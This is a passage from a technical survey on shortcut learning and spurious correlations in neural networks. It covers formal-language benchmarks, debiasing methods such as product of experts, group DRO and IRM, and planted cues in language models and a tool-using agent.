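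Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, designed their 18-language benchmark, FLaRe, with this problem in mind. They first choose each example's label, with equal chances for both. For an accepted string in a regular language, they then choose a length uniformly from those available and sample a string of that length from the automaton, so the automaton's probability of stopping doesn't determine string length. The probabilities printed in Dan and colleagues' paper would give rejected strings an average length of 11.5 symbols and accepted ones 19, so length would also be a cue in their data.

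For a negative example, Butoi and colleagues draw a completely random string half of the time. Otherwise they take a string from the language and insert, replace or delete symbols, usually as few as possible. An edited string can still belong to the language (deleting a 1 in the odd-zeros language leaves the label unchanged), so they test each candidate for membership and try again if it belongs. The combined score can still overstate what a network has learned. If half of the negatives are random and half are edited by one replacement, the network that checks five symbols would score about 75 percent overall, which looks like partial mastery of the rule. Reporting accuracy on the edited strings separately would show that it has learned almost nothing about the rest of the string.

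Trivial baselines are a quicker check, and they can reveal a problem before anyone trains a large network. One can fit a simple classifier to the length of the string, the share of each symbol, and the first and last few symbols. If the classifier does well on the in-distribution test, a network's high score on that test is weak evidence that it has learned the whole rule. The experimenter then has to decide whether the cue is part of the rule. In a language defined by which symbol is more common, for example, the network should use the share of each symbol. A baseline is also useful on the changed test set, as the constant answer 0 is in the chunk task.

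### Recurrent networks and transformers compared

Butoi and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers on FLaRe. They counted an architecture as successful on a language if it generalized perfectly to longer strings. All three succeeded only on regular languages and on Majority, a slightly more complex language. Among these languages, the recurrent networks succeeded on more than the transformer did. Extra training objectives, such as predicting the next symbol, sometimes helped, but none helped on every language and architecture. A transformer may still be able to represent the other languages, because these results only show which solutions training found.

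Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, asked how much training data different architectures need even when the test examples come from the training distribution. They compared a six-layer transformer, a one-layer LSTM and a dense state-space model, a recurrent network that multiplies its memory at each step by a matrix that depends on the input. The main task is to add a list of numbers modulo m, which a network can do by keeping a running total. The conference version of the paper reports over 200,000 experiments.

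They also varied how much help the network got. For the list 2 1 0 3 4 and m = 5, it had to either give only the final answer, 0, write the running totals 2 3 3 1 0 after reading the whole list (chain of thought), or give each running total as soon as it read the corresponding number. They then searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 training runs learned the task. The table shows the size of that set for addition modulo 5.

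| Training signal | Longest list | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 10 | not learned | 707 | 285 |
| | 20 | not learned | not learned | 1,000 |
| Running totals after the list | 10 | 1,100 | 28,400 | 19,500 |
| | 20 | 1,700 | 68,100 | not learned |
| Running total at each number | 10 | 14,500 | 107 | 17 |
| | 20 | 2 million | 80 | 10 |

The transformer needed the least data when it could write the totals after reading the list, probably because it could then attend to the totals it had already written. The recurrent networks struggled with this format because they had to remember the whole list before writing anything. They did best when they could give each total immediately. Ranking the architectures without saying which training signal they received would therefore be misleading.

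Success required a validation loss below 0.0001, so "not learned" covers a wide range of results. The LSTM missed this threshold for final answers on lists of up to 30 numbers, but its accuracy on lists of 60 was essentially perfect. The measure also takes the best of 15 runs, so a typical run may need more data than the measure suggests.

#### One solution for all lengths, or one for each

Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained a separate network for each list length and added up the examples these networks needed. They divided this total by the number of examples one network needed to learn all the lengths together. A ratio well above 1 suggests that what a network learns at one length also helps at the others.

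For final answers modulo 5, the ratio was 21 for the LSTM and 35 for the dense state-space model, but 0.82 for the transformer. With chain of thought, it was about 1 for the recurrent networks and 0.28 for the transformer. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the transformer's solutions for different lengths interfere with each other. The ratio may also be below 1 because the separate networks had an easier task. When all lists have the same length, each number and each total is always in the same place, so a network can learn a rule about positions that would fail on mixed lengths.

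The transformer did not perform meaningfully above chance in any of 324 settings on lists twice as long as any in training. This is consistent with it having learned a separate solution for each length, but it is not conclusive, because untrained position vectors could also explain the failure. The model follows the design of GPT-2, which learns a vector for each absolute position, and the vectors for the additional positions were never trained. Shintani's transformer collapsed for a similar reason when only the layout changed.

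*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) supports the broader claim that transformers don't usually simulate an automaton step by step. The paper uses "shortcut" to mean a shallow computation that replaces many sequential steps. Accuracy dropped sharply when the test distribution changed. Transformers did learn a robust step-by-step solution when they could write down intermediate states and their attention favoured recent symbols, but this solution was slower than the shallow computation.

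Recurrent networks can have the same problem. An LSTM trained only on lists of ten numbers could add modulo 3 on new lists of that length but performed at chance on lists of twenty. Ebrahimi and colleagues' LSTMs generalized much better when the training lists varied in length.

### Transformers with the same accuracy and different responses

In the examples so far, a wrong rule eventually led to a low score on some test. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained 75 transformers that all reached at least 99.9 percent accuracy on the training distribution, then looked for differences between them. Each training document assigns values to items and ends with a question about one item's value. For example, a document might give Anna's town as Rome three times and then as Oslo once, with statements about other people in between. The correct answer is the latest value, Oslo.

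Oslo is also the rarest value. In every training document, the latest value for the item in question appears once and the earlier value several times, so the latest value is always the rarest. To separate the two properties, Liao and Liang kept the first "Rome" and changed the other two to "Oslo". Oslo is still the latest value, but Rome is now the rarest. They measured whether this edit raised or lowered the odds of Rome relative to Oslo. If the odds rise, the model is responding to rarity, and if they fall, repeating Oslo has made it more likely. The edit can shift the odds without changing the model's answer.

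They varied two settings, the number of times the old value occurs and the distance from the last update to the question, and trained three transformers with different random seeds for each of 25 combinations. In 13 of the 25, the share of documents on which the edit raised the odds of Rome differed by more than 30 percentage points between seeds. The widest spread was 10, 48 and 98 percent. Testing 400 documents gives a standard error of only 2.5 points, so someone who had trained a single network could have confidently concluded either that the edit usually raises the odds of Rome or that it usually doesn't.

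The response can also change within a run. One transformer learned to look up the right item around step 4,600, but the effect of the edit reversed around step 12,000, with no change in accuracy. Averages over many runs were more regular. The share rose from 48 percent when the old value occurred three times to 96 percent when it occurred twelve times, then fell to 88 percent at sixteen, mainly because of one seed.

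#### Checking the generator before training

Liao and Liang also had to keep out shortcuts they did not want to study. If the last update always came at the same distance from the question, a model could copy the value at that position without reading what the question was about. They therefore varied the distance, which also discourages the positional shortcut in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. With three equally likely distances, always copying from one position is right a third of the time, and with 17 it is right 6 percent of the time. The transformers still learned this shortcut first, and their accuracy stayed near the most it could achieve for thousands of steps before they learned to find the right item. Liao and Liang could recognise this stage because they knew that limit in advance.

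They capped repetitions at sixteen because more copies would have formed a solid block just before the update, which would have revealed the item without the question. They left one other correlation in place because removing it would have created a new perfect shortcut for short distances. Before training, they checked five properties of the generator on 1,500 documents for every combination of settings, and found that four held exactly and one held only partly.

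#### Looking inside the network

Liao and Liang infer their models' rules by editing inputs and measuring changes in the output odds. Intervening on the network's own computation can reveal more. *Attend or Perish* (2025) changes the attention of transformers on algorithmic tasks and reports gains of up to 90 percentage points in out-of-distribution accuracy. The models must already have had much of what they needed to answer correctly, but errors in attention kept them from using it, which an accuracy score alone could not have shown.

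Synthetic tasks suit this kind of check because the experimenter knows the correct intermediate steps, such as an automaton's state after each symbol. Still, a mechanism that accounts for a network's answers may not uniquely identify its rule. Liao and Liang cite work in which almost completely separate circuits within a network were each a faithful and complete account of the same behaviour.

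## Planted cues in natural-language data as a test of remedies

When researchers plant a cue in real text, they have no formula for the true rule, but they can train a second model on the same data without the cue. The second model's accuracy shows how much a remedy could restore.

### Text length as a cue

Baillargeon, Cossette and Lamontagne (2022), in *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature*, found this cue while classifying insurance claims. Catastrophic claims contained 300 documents on average, while benign claims contained 50, and the recurrent networks relied mainly on this difference.

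They first trained LSTMs on sequences of random vectors, where only length could separate the two classes. When the lengths had the same distribution in both classes, accuracy was 50 percent. It rose to 71, 95 and 100 percent as the overlap between the distributions fell to 50, 10 and 0 percent. With an overlap of v, the best rule based on length has an accuracy of 1 − v/2, or 75, 95 and 100 percent here, so the LSTMs used nearly all the information in the lengths at these overlaps. At an overlap of 80 percent, they scored only 51 percent, while the best rule would score 60.

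The test with real text used Amazon reviews labelled as positive or negative. It kept only negative reviews of at least 90 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and positive reviews of at most 79. The remaining reviews had their original text and labels, but length now predicted the label perfectly.

| Training | All test reviews | Lengths as in training | Lengths reversed | Reversed reviews, altered to training lengths |
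|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 94.7% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 92.8% |
| Selected by length | 53.2% | 100.0% | 7.0% | 90.4% |
| Selected by length, with weight decay | 76.6% | 89.6% | 63.9% | 82.3% |

The third column of scores comes from a cue-conflict test, in which positive reviews were long and negative ones were short. The LSTM scored 7.0 percent, which shows that it followed length. Even this score may overstate the influence of the text, because the test included reviews of 80 to 89 words, a range missing from training, and a rule based only on length would get some of these right.

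For the last column, Baillargeon and colleagues shortened the long positive reviews and repeated the text of the short negative ones to lengthen them. The same untreated LSTM then scored 90.4 percent, so the reviews in the conflict test were not inherently harder to classify. But the score doesn't show that the LSTM had learned to read sentiment, because the changes made length agree with the label again.

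#### The remedy

Weight decay adds a pull towards zero to every training step. With learning rate η and penalty λ, a weight w changes to

w − η · (gradient of the loss + λw).

Under a penalty on large weights, a network can keep a large weight only if it continues to reduce the loss. On the random sequences, a penalty of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 100 to 50 percent, so the LSTM no longer learned length. On the reviews, a penalty of 0.045 raised accuracy on the conflict test from 7.0 to 63.9 percent. The LSTM still did 26 points better when length agreed with the label, and its accuracy on all test reviews was still 18 points below that of the LSTM trained without the length gap. This fits the finding of Qiu and colleagues on Boolean tasks that a network can still rely on a cue despite such a penalty.

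Dropout did not help at rates of 25, 50 or 75 percent. Setting random inputs to zero leaves the number of steps unchanged, so an LSTM can still count them. Making the LSTM smaller did not help either, probably because counting takes little capacity.

### Subtracting a known bias

Weight decay requires no knowledge of the cue. If researchers know roughly where the cue is, they can train one model to exploit it and a second model to learn what the first one misses. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) tested this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

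They put a label and the word "and" in front of the second sentence, for example "contradiction and". The label was correct in a share p of the training examples and random in the rest, and it was always random in the test set. At p = 0.9 the prefix is right in 93 percent of training examples, because a random label is right a third of the time. Ordinary training still worked when the cue was mild, but at p = 0.9 accuracy was about 20 points lower than with data that lacked the cue.

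The remedy of He and colleagues starts with a biased model that receives only the second sentence. This model can't compare the two sentences, so it has to use the prefix and whatever else the second sentence gives away. They then freeze it and train the main model on the combined prediction

p_combined(y | x) ∝ p_biased(y | second sentence) · p_main(y | x).

At test time they use only the main model.

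Suppose the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the main model has learned nothing yet. The combined probability is then 0.9, so the example has a weight of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 in the gradient, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. If the prefix is wrong and the biased model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.05, the weight is 0.95. An ordinary network weights examples in much the same way after it has learned a cue, as in the Boolean tasks, but here the cue is in a separate model that the researchers can discard.

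The main model also starts with the weak gradients that slowed learning in those tasks. He and colleagues found that it converged slowly. They trained BERT for 8 passes through the data instead of 4, and the other networks for 80 instead of 30. With the remedy, accuracy fell by at most about 5 points as the cue grew stronger.

The method fails at p = 1 because the biased model predicts every training label perfectly, so the combined prediction has no error and the main model receives no gradient. The main model performed at chance on the test set, as did the ordinarily trained models. He et al. conclude that such a dataset needs additional information, such as new examples.

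They also tried deleting every training example that the biased model got right. This can reverse a bias instead of removing it, because the remaining examples are those where the bias points to a wrong label. When the biased model used only which words occurred, two of the three networks trained on the remaining examples scored 22 and 27 percent on the ordinary SNLI test, below the 34 percent they would have scored by always giving the most common label.

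#### When the bias depends on something else in the text

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, developed the same formula at the same time and call it the bias product. They also state the assumption behind it. Split an input into the biased part x_b and everything else, x_r. If the two are independent once the label c is known, then

p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) · p(c | x_b) / p(c).

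With equally common labels, dividing the full prediction by the biased one leaves exactly what the rest of the text says about the label.

To test this, Clark and colleagues planted three cues in MultiNLI, another dataset for the same task. Each cue puts one of three tokens, one per label, in front of the second sentence. The "indicator" token matches the correct label 80 percent of the time. The "excluder" token matches it only 3 percent of the time, so it usually rules out one label. In the "dependent" version, the sentence also ends in 0 or 1. It ends in 0 in 80 percent of examples, and the first token then matches the label with probability 0.9. When it ends in 1, the first token is random. The biased model receives only the first token, which breaks the independence assumption.

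| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Bias product | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned mixture | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, with random tokens in training | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

All scores are from test sets with random tokens. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the biased model assigns to the correct label. It does little against the excluder because that probability is about 50 percent for nearly every example, so the weights are almost equal.

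The bias product's result on the dependent cue follows from the definitions. The first token is right in 79 percent of all training examples, so the biased model gives the token's label 79 percent and each other label 11 percent, whether the sentence ends in 0 or 1. If a text offers no other evidence and ends in 1, the combined prediction should be a third for each label, so the main model has to give the token's label 6 percent and each of the others 47. If the same text ends in 0, the main model has to give the token's label 55 percent. The main model therefore learns to correct the biased model's errors, and these corrections remain when the researchers remove the biased model. Clark and colleagues found that on sentences ending in 1, the main model alone gave the token's label 22.5 percent on average, where an unbiased model would give 33.

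Their learned mixture lets the main model decide how far to trust the biased one:

p_combined ∝ p_main · p_biased^g(x),

where g(x) is a number of at least zero that the main model computes from the input. On the dependent cue, g was 0.00 where the token was random and averaged 1.91 elsewhere, so the main model no longer had to compensate.

This freedom also lets the main model set g near zero everywhere and learn the bias itself, which happened on a reading-comprehension dataset where g averaged 0.13. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty on low-confidence contributions from the biased model. On visual questions with changed answer frequencies, the penalty raised accuracy from 48.7 to 52.1 percent, compared with 39.2 percent for ordinary training. They had no separate data with a similar shift, so they chose the penalty's strength using the test set, which probably inflates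 these gains somewhat.

### Training on the worst group

If the training data contain labels for the spurious feature, researchers can do without a biased model. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, divides the examples into groups and minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over models: the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss in g.

Each combination of label and spurious feature forms one group. A model that relies on the feature has a high loss on the groups where the feature predicts the wrong label, so training concentrates on those groups.

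Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO fails for large networks when used on its own. Such a network can fit every training example, and when the average training loss is zero, so is the worst group's, so the errors appear only on new examples. Combining group DRO with a stronger penalty on large weights than usual, or with stopping training early, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on a language inference task and two image tasks.

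#### Why weighting whole groups can fail

Group DRO also depends on how the researchers draw the groups. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a spurious feature S and a label Y, which each take the values 0 and 1. In the ideal data the two are independent and each value is equally common. The training data consist of two groups of equal size:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with Y = 1 when S = 0 | 50% | 0% |
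| Share with Y = 1 when S = 1 | 100% | 50% |

In group 1, S = 1 always goes with Y = 1. In group 2, S = 0 always goes with Y = 0. Give group 1 the weight q and group 2 the weight 1 − q, and suppose that both values of S are equally common in each group. Then

P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = q · 1 + (1 − q) · ½ = (1 + q)/2

P(Y = 1 | S = 0) = q · ½ + (1 − q) · 0 = q/2.

To match the ideal data, both probabilities must be one half. The first requires q = 0 and the second q = 1, so no weighting achieves both. The two probabilities always differ by one half, so changing the weights doesn't even reduce the correlation.

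The argument holds as long as both values of S occur in both groups, even if S isn't evenly split. The share for S = 1 is then a weighted average of 100 and 50 percent, and the share for S = 0 is a weighted average of 50 and 0 percent. They could be equal only if both were exactly 50 percent. That would again require group 1 to have no weight in one average and all the weight in the other, which is impossible when both values occur in both groups.

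Weighting examples individually solves the problem. The examples that contradict the correlation have either S = 0 and Y = 1, all in group 1, or S = 1 and Y = 0, all in group 2. If S is split evenly, each of these two kinds makes up an eighth of the data, while the two kinds that follow the correlation make up three eighths each. Tripling the weight of the contradicting examples gives all four combinations of S and Y equal total weight.

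#### Group-conditional DRO and its results

Zhou and colleagues' fix, group-conditional DRO, weights both examples and groups. It sorts the examples within each group by loss. Those with the highest losses get a weight of 1/β, and the others get a weight equal to their group's share of the training set. With β = 0.2 and two groups of equal size, the 11 percent of each group with the highest losses get a weight of 5 and the rest get 0.5. The method recomputes these example weights during training and updates the group weights at every step.

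They tested it on three real datasets with cues that nobody had planted. The CelebA task was to classify hair colour in photographs, where blond men are rare. The MultiNLI task was to classify sentence pairs, where negations usually go with contradiction. The third task was to classify tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, where dialect correlates with the label. A "clean" partition has a group for every combination of label and spurious feature, while each group in the "mixed" partitions contains several combinations. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of the clean partition.

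| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO, clean groups | Group DRO, mixed groups | Group-conditional DRO, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

With mixed groups, group DRO was hardly better than ordinary training, while the new method recovered much of the loss. When a clustering program formed the groups of tweets, the new method reached 45.1 percent, against 32.8 for group DRO. However, it lowered average accuracy from about 80 to 72 percent on tweets grouped by dialect. It also still required some clean groups, which Zhou and colleagues used on the validation set to choose between models.

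The mixed groups for CelebA and MultiNLI are meant to be difficult, but the CelebA groups don't reproduce the impossibility in the proof. The first group contains no blond men and the second no blond women. According to the published counts, giving each picture in the second group about 4.7 times the weight of one in the first would make blond hair equally common among men and women, at 8 percent. Group DRO isn't designed to find that weighting, since it adjusts the weights using only each group's average loss. Blond men make up less than 3 percent of the second group, so even a high loss on them barely raises the group's average.

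Neither form of DRO could have repaired the marker shortcut in Zhou and colleagues' own chunk task, because every training sequence fits the shortcut and there are no counterexamples to weight. Group-conditional DRO also assumes that most high-loss examples contradict the cue. But mislabelled or difficult examples also have high losses, and in Qiu and colleagues' staircase task most of the misclassified examples were not counterexamples.

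### A second cue takes the place of the first

A higher score on a conflict test for one cue doesn't show what a model uses instead. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six datasets with two planted cues each and applied the remedies to only one of them. Three datasets contain pairs of number sequences, and the model has to decide:

- whether the first number of one sequence is greater than that of the other,
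- whether the sum of the first five numbers is greater, or
- whether either of these sums is divisible by 7, 11 or 13.

The other three contain pairs of English sentences. They require recognising synonyms and antonyms, evaluating statements with "and" and "or", and working out what a pronoun refers to.

The targeted cue is a token that goes with one label, such as a 1 or a 2 somewhere in a number sequence. The hidden cue is an overlap between the two inputs. For example, the last numbers of both sequences match if the label is 1, and the second-to-last numbers match if it is 0. The two cues are independent of each other and of the feature in the true rule.

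Ravichander and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with reweighting, with the product formula (often called product of experts), and with confidence regularization. The last method trains a new model on softened versions of an ordinary model's predictions. If the ordinary model gives a label the probability z, and a biased model gives the correct label the probability p, the new target is

z^(1−p) / (z^(1−p) + (1 − z)^(1−p)).

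For z = 0.99 and p = 0.9, the target falls to 0.61. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the target falls to 0.5. The new model thus learns to be less confident on examples where the cue would have given the answer.

Reliance on a cue is the fraction of the model's answers that match the label the cue suggests. A model that ignores the cue scores about 0.5. Reweighting and the product formula both lowered reliance on the targeted cue from between 0.85 and 0.99 to about 0.5 on every task. The next table shows reliance on the hidden cue.

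| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Greater sum | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Divisibility | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Synonyms | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| "And" and "or" | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Pronouns | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Reweighting and the product formula increased reliance on the hidden cue on all six tasks. Confidence regularization increased it on only three, although Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing consistently had this effect. The main pattern also held for DeBERTa, a larger and newer model.

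This shift is expected because the formulas reduce the contribution of examples that the first cue explains. On the remaining examples, a second cue and the true rule both reduce the loss, so the model learns whichever is easier. Accuracy changed little on a test set that contained neither cue. On the "and" and "or" task, it stayed between 94 and 100 percent even though reliance on the hidden cue rose, so a model can learn the rule and still rely on a cue when one is present.

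On divisibility and pronouns, accuracy without cues was about 50 percent before and after treatment. Ravichander and colleagues made new datasets without the hidden cue to test whether it was the cause, but the treated models still performed at chance on both tasks. The models could not learn the rule from these data, so they had no rule to use when a shortcut was removed. On the easiest number task, by contrast, reweighting against the only cue raised accuracy from 86.7 to 95.5 percent.

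They also measured each task's difficulty by description length, but this did not explain the English results. The pronoun task had almost the same description length as the "and" and "or" task (480 against 477), but the models mastered one and learned nothing on the other.

### Invariant risk minimization under three kinds of bias

The debiasing methods described so far all need either a biased model or group labels. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead uses training data from several sources, called environments. It assumes that the true relation between text and label stays the same across environments, while the strength of a spurious correlation varies. It looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

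Searching for such a representation directly is too hard, so researchers usually minimize an approximation:

sum over environments e of [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the model's output before it is converted into probabilities, and Rₑ is the model's average loss in environment e. The number w only scales the output. If changing w would lower the loss in one environment, the model is not optimal there, and a penalty applies.

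Suppose there are two labels and a token matches the label 70 percent of the time in one environment and 90 percent in the other. The best output for a model that uses only this token is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the first and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in the second. No single value is best in both, so a model that uses the token is penalized in at least one of them. It can avoid the penalty by giving the token no weight.

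Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on three ways a spurious correlation can arise. The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which topic a news article covered, and whether a film plot belonged to a thriller or a romance.

- **The label produces the cue.** They inserted a token before common words such as "the" and "of". It matched the label with probability 0.7 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, and never in the test.
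- **A hidden confounder produces both.** An unobserved variable influenced the label and, separately, a planted textual feature. The feature reflected this variable with an error rate of 1 or 10 percent in training and was always reversed in the test.
- **Selection produces the correlation.** They kept texts so that a feature agreed with the label in 70 or 90 percent of cases, and tested only on texts where it disagreed.

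Each cell gives the accuracy on the test with the reversed cue, first for ordinary training and then for IRM.

| Origin of the bias | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounder | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points, and lost 2 to 12 points on the in-distribution test. The evidence is strongest for tokens produced by the label and for selection. For the confounder, an appendix with results for different values of λ contradicts the main table. In the appendix, ordinary training is more accurate than IRM on all three datasets and at every level of label noise, although Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRM consistently outperformed it. The appendix results are averages over several correlation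 strengths, but this doesn't by itself explain why the order is reversed on every dataset.

IRM also needs a confounder's effect on the label to be stable. In the main experiment, the environments differed only in how accurately the planted feature reflected the hidden variable. If the variable's effect on the label also changes, the relation IRM is supposed to preserve is no longer invariant, and Grunenwald and colleagues expect IRM to fail. For tasks such as film genre, where the label shapes the text, the label proportions must also stay the same across environments. The researchers kept these proportions balanced throughout.

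The environments must differ in the strength of the cue, or IRM's penalty can't separate the cue from the true feature. A small difference was often enough to help, and a larger one tended to help more. The experimenters built this difference into the data, which is much harder to do when nobody knows the cue. Earlier work that used MultiNLI's natural genres as environments found little benefit from IRM.

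Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model. This allows a clean comparison of the two training objectives, but the penalty might not constrain a fully trained network. If the network fits every training example with near certainty, the slope in the formula is close to zero in every environment, whichever features the network uses. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found the same difficulty with group DRO. Grunenwald and colleagues also chose λ by accuracy under the reversed cue, so the gains come partly from tuning on the kind of shift the method was meant to handle.

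IRM also helped with an association that nobody had planted, the one between gender and profession in biographies. The strength of this association differed between two training environments, and its direction was reversed in the test. IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43 to 79 percent.

A cue with a meaning of its own was harder to remove. The cues were names in film reviews, with Morgan Freeman appearing mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. With a penalty of λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with the misleading name rose from 57.4 to 67.1 percent, but accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9 to 71.6 percent. A smaller penalty of λ = 10 slightly raised accuracy over all test conditions, from 73.9 to 74.5 percent, but most of the sensitivity to the names remained.

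## Planted correlations in large language models and agents

In the film reviews, the names Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler were hard to neutralise, perhaps because the language model already had associations with them. An LSTM trained from scratch on number sequences starts with no associations with the number 2. Researchers who plant a cue in a pretrained model therefore need to know how the model responded to the cue before training, and what the same training does without it. Large models also write text and operate other software, so a cue can affect what they write and do as well as the labels they assign.

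### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with its subject area. They took pairs of names, such as Paris and France, from a database of Wikipedia facts and sorted them by relation, such as country, genre or occupation. They gave each relation its own sequence of parts of speech. For example, all country facts had the pattern of "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording neutral so that it would not reveal the relation.

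Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects. At each size, they used a base version and a version already trained to follow instructions. The models had to supply the second name. The researchers tested them by putting pairs from one relation into another relation's pattern, such as a country pair in the pattern for genres, and by varying the wording within each pattern. The table shows accuracy for the instruction-trained models, first with the relation's own pattern and then with another relation's.

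| Wording | Parts of speech as in training | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | yes | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | yes | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | yes | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words | yes | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | no | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

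With the training words, the six models' average accuracy fell from about 93 to 42 percent. The mean of 0.51 ± 0.06 in the paper's abstract is the size of this drop, according to the tables, not an accuracy.

Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning, because the models did about as well with antonyms as with synonyms. The test sentences make this less certain. In the antonym version of the country sentence, the subject is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment" with the object, which still implies that they are connected. The random-word versions kept the same parts of speech, but none of the six models scored above 28 percent on them in the relation's own pattern, so the grammatical pattern alone was not enough. The largest model lost 34 points on paraphrases, which change the pattern but can reuse some of its words. It had probably associated particular words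 with the relation as well.

It is also debatable whether the pattern is a spurious feature in these data. Catalonia is in Spain and is also a region, and when the rest of the sentence is neutral, only the pattern indicates which fact to give. When the researchers put Catalonia into the pattern for facts about what kind of thing something is, the model answered "province". They counted this as an error because Catalonia was paired with Spain, but answers of this kind had followed that pattern throughout training. Other errors make less sense, such as "river" for the French department of Tarn-et-Garonne. A fairer cue-conflict test would state one relation explicitly in a sentence that follows the pattern of another.

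#### Models they had not trained

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the effect in existing models, using FlanV2, a collection of training data made by filling fixed sentence templates. They knew that OLMo-2-7B had trained on FlanV2, but not which templates had gone with which examples, so they tried each input in every template. If the model answered correctly, they counted the template as in-domain for that input, and otherwise as cross-domain. They then reworded the templates in both groups and compared the scores.

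On sentiment-labelled tweets with words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85 percent in-domain and 48 percent cross-domain. GPT-4o scored 69 and 36 percent, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 33 percent on both.

The procedure sorts templates by whether the model succeeds on them. A synonym version closely copies the original template, so a model that fails on the original will probably fail on the copy too, whatever the reason. Any model that is sensitive to wording could therefore show a gap, even if it had never seen FlanV2. Running the procedure on a dataset that the model certainly did not train on would measure this gap. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on FlanV2.

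### A cue that changes which tool an agent uses

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, and use the results. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted cues in the training questions of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Of the 1,000 questions, half were factual and suited to web search, and half were mathematical and suited to a Python interpreter. They trained the agent with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model answer each question several times and then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward depended only on the final answer.

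In each training run, one cue appeared in all the factual questions and in none of the mathematical ones. The researchers then gave the agent mathematical questions with and without the cue and recorded how often it searched the web. This is a cue-conflict test of tool choice, because the cue is associated with searching but the question doesn't require it. Each cell shows the search rate without the cue, then with it.

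| Cue in the factual training questions | DeepMath (in training) | GSM8K (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the final answer between answer tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| Label that looks like a web index entry | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Tag with the word "REFERENCE" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

Adding the cue to a question changed the search rate by less than 2 percentage points in agents trained the same way without a cue, and by less than half a point in the original model. The agents trained with the cue had therefore learned the link during training and carried it over to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This would have been easy to miss by checking only final answers. With the web index label, the agent searched on 40 percent of GSM8K questions, but its accuracy was 83.0 percent, compared with 84.4 percent without the label.

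#### What made a cue effective

Yang and colleagues also planted programming-related cues in the mathematical questions, such as a notebook cell header. The agent trained with these cues did not use Python on factual questions any more than agents trained without a cue. This may be because it barely learned the mathematical task. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent, while its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45 and 50 percent.

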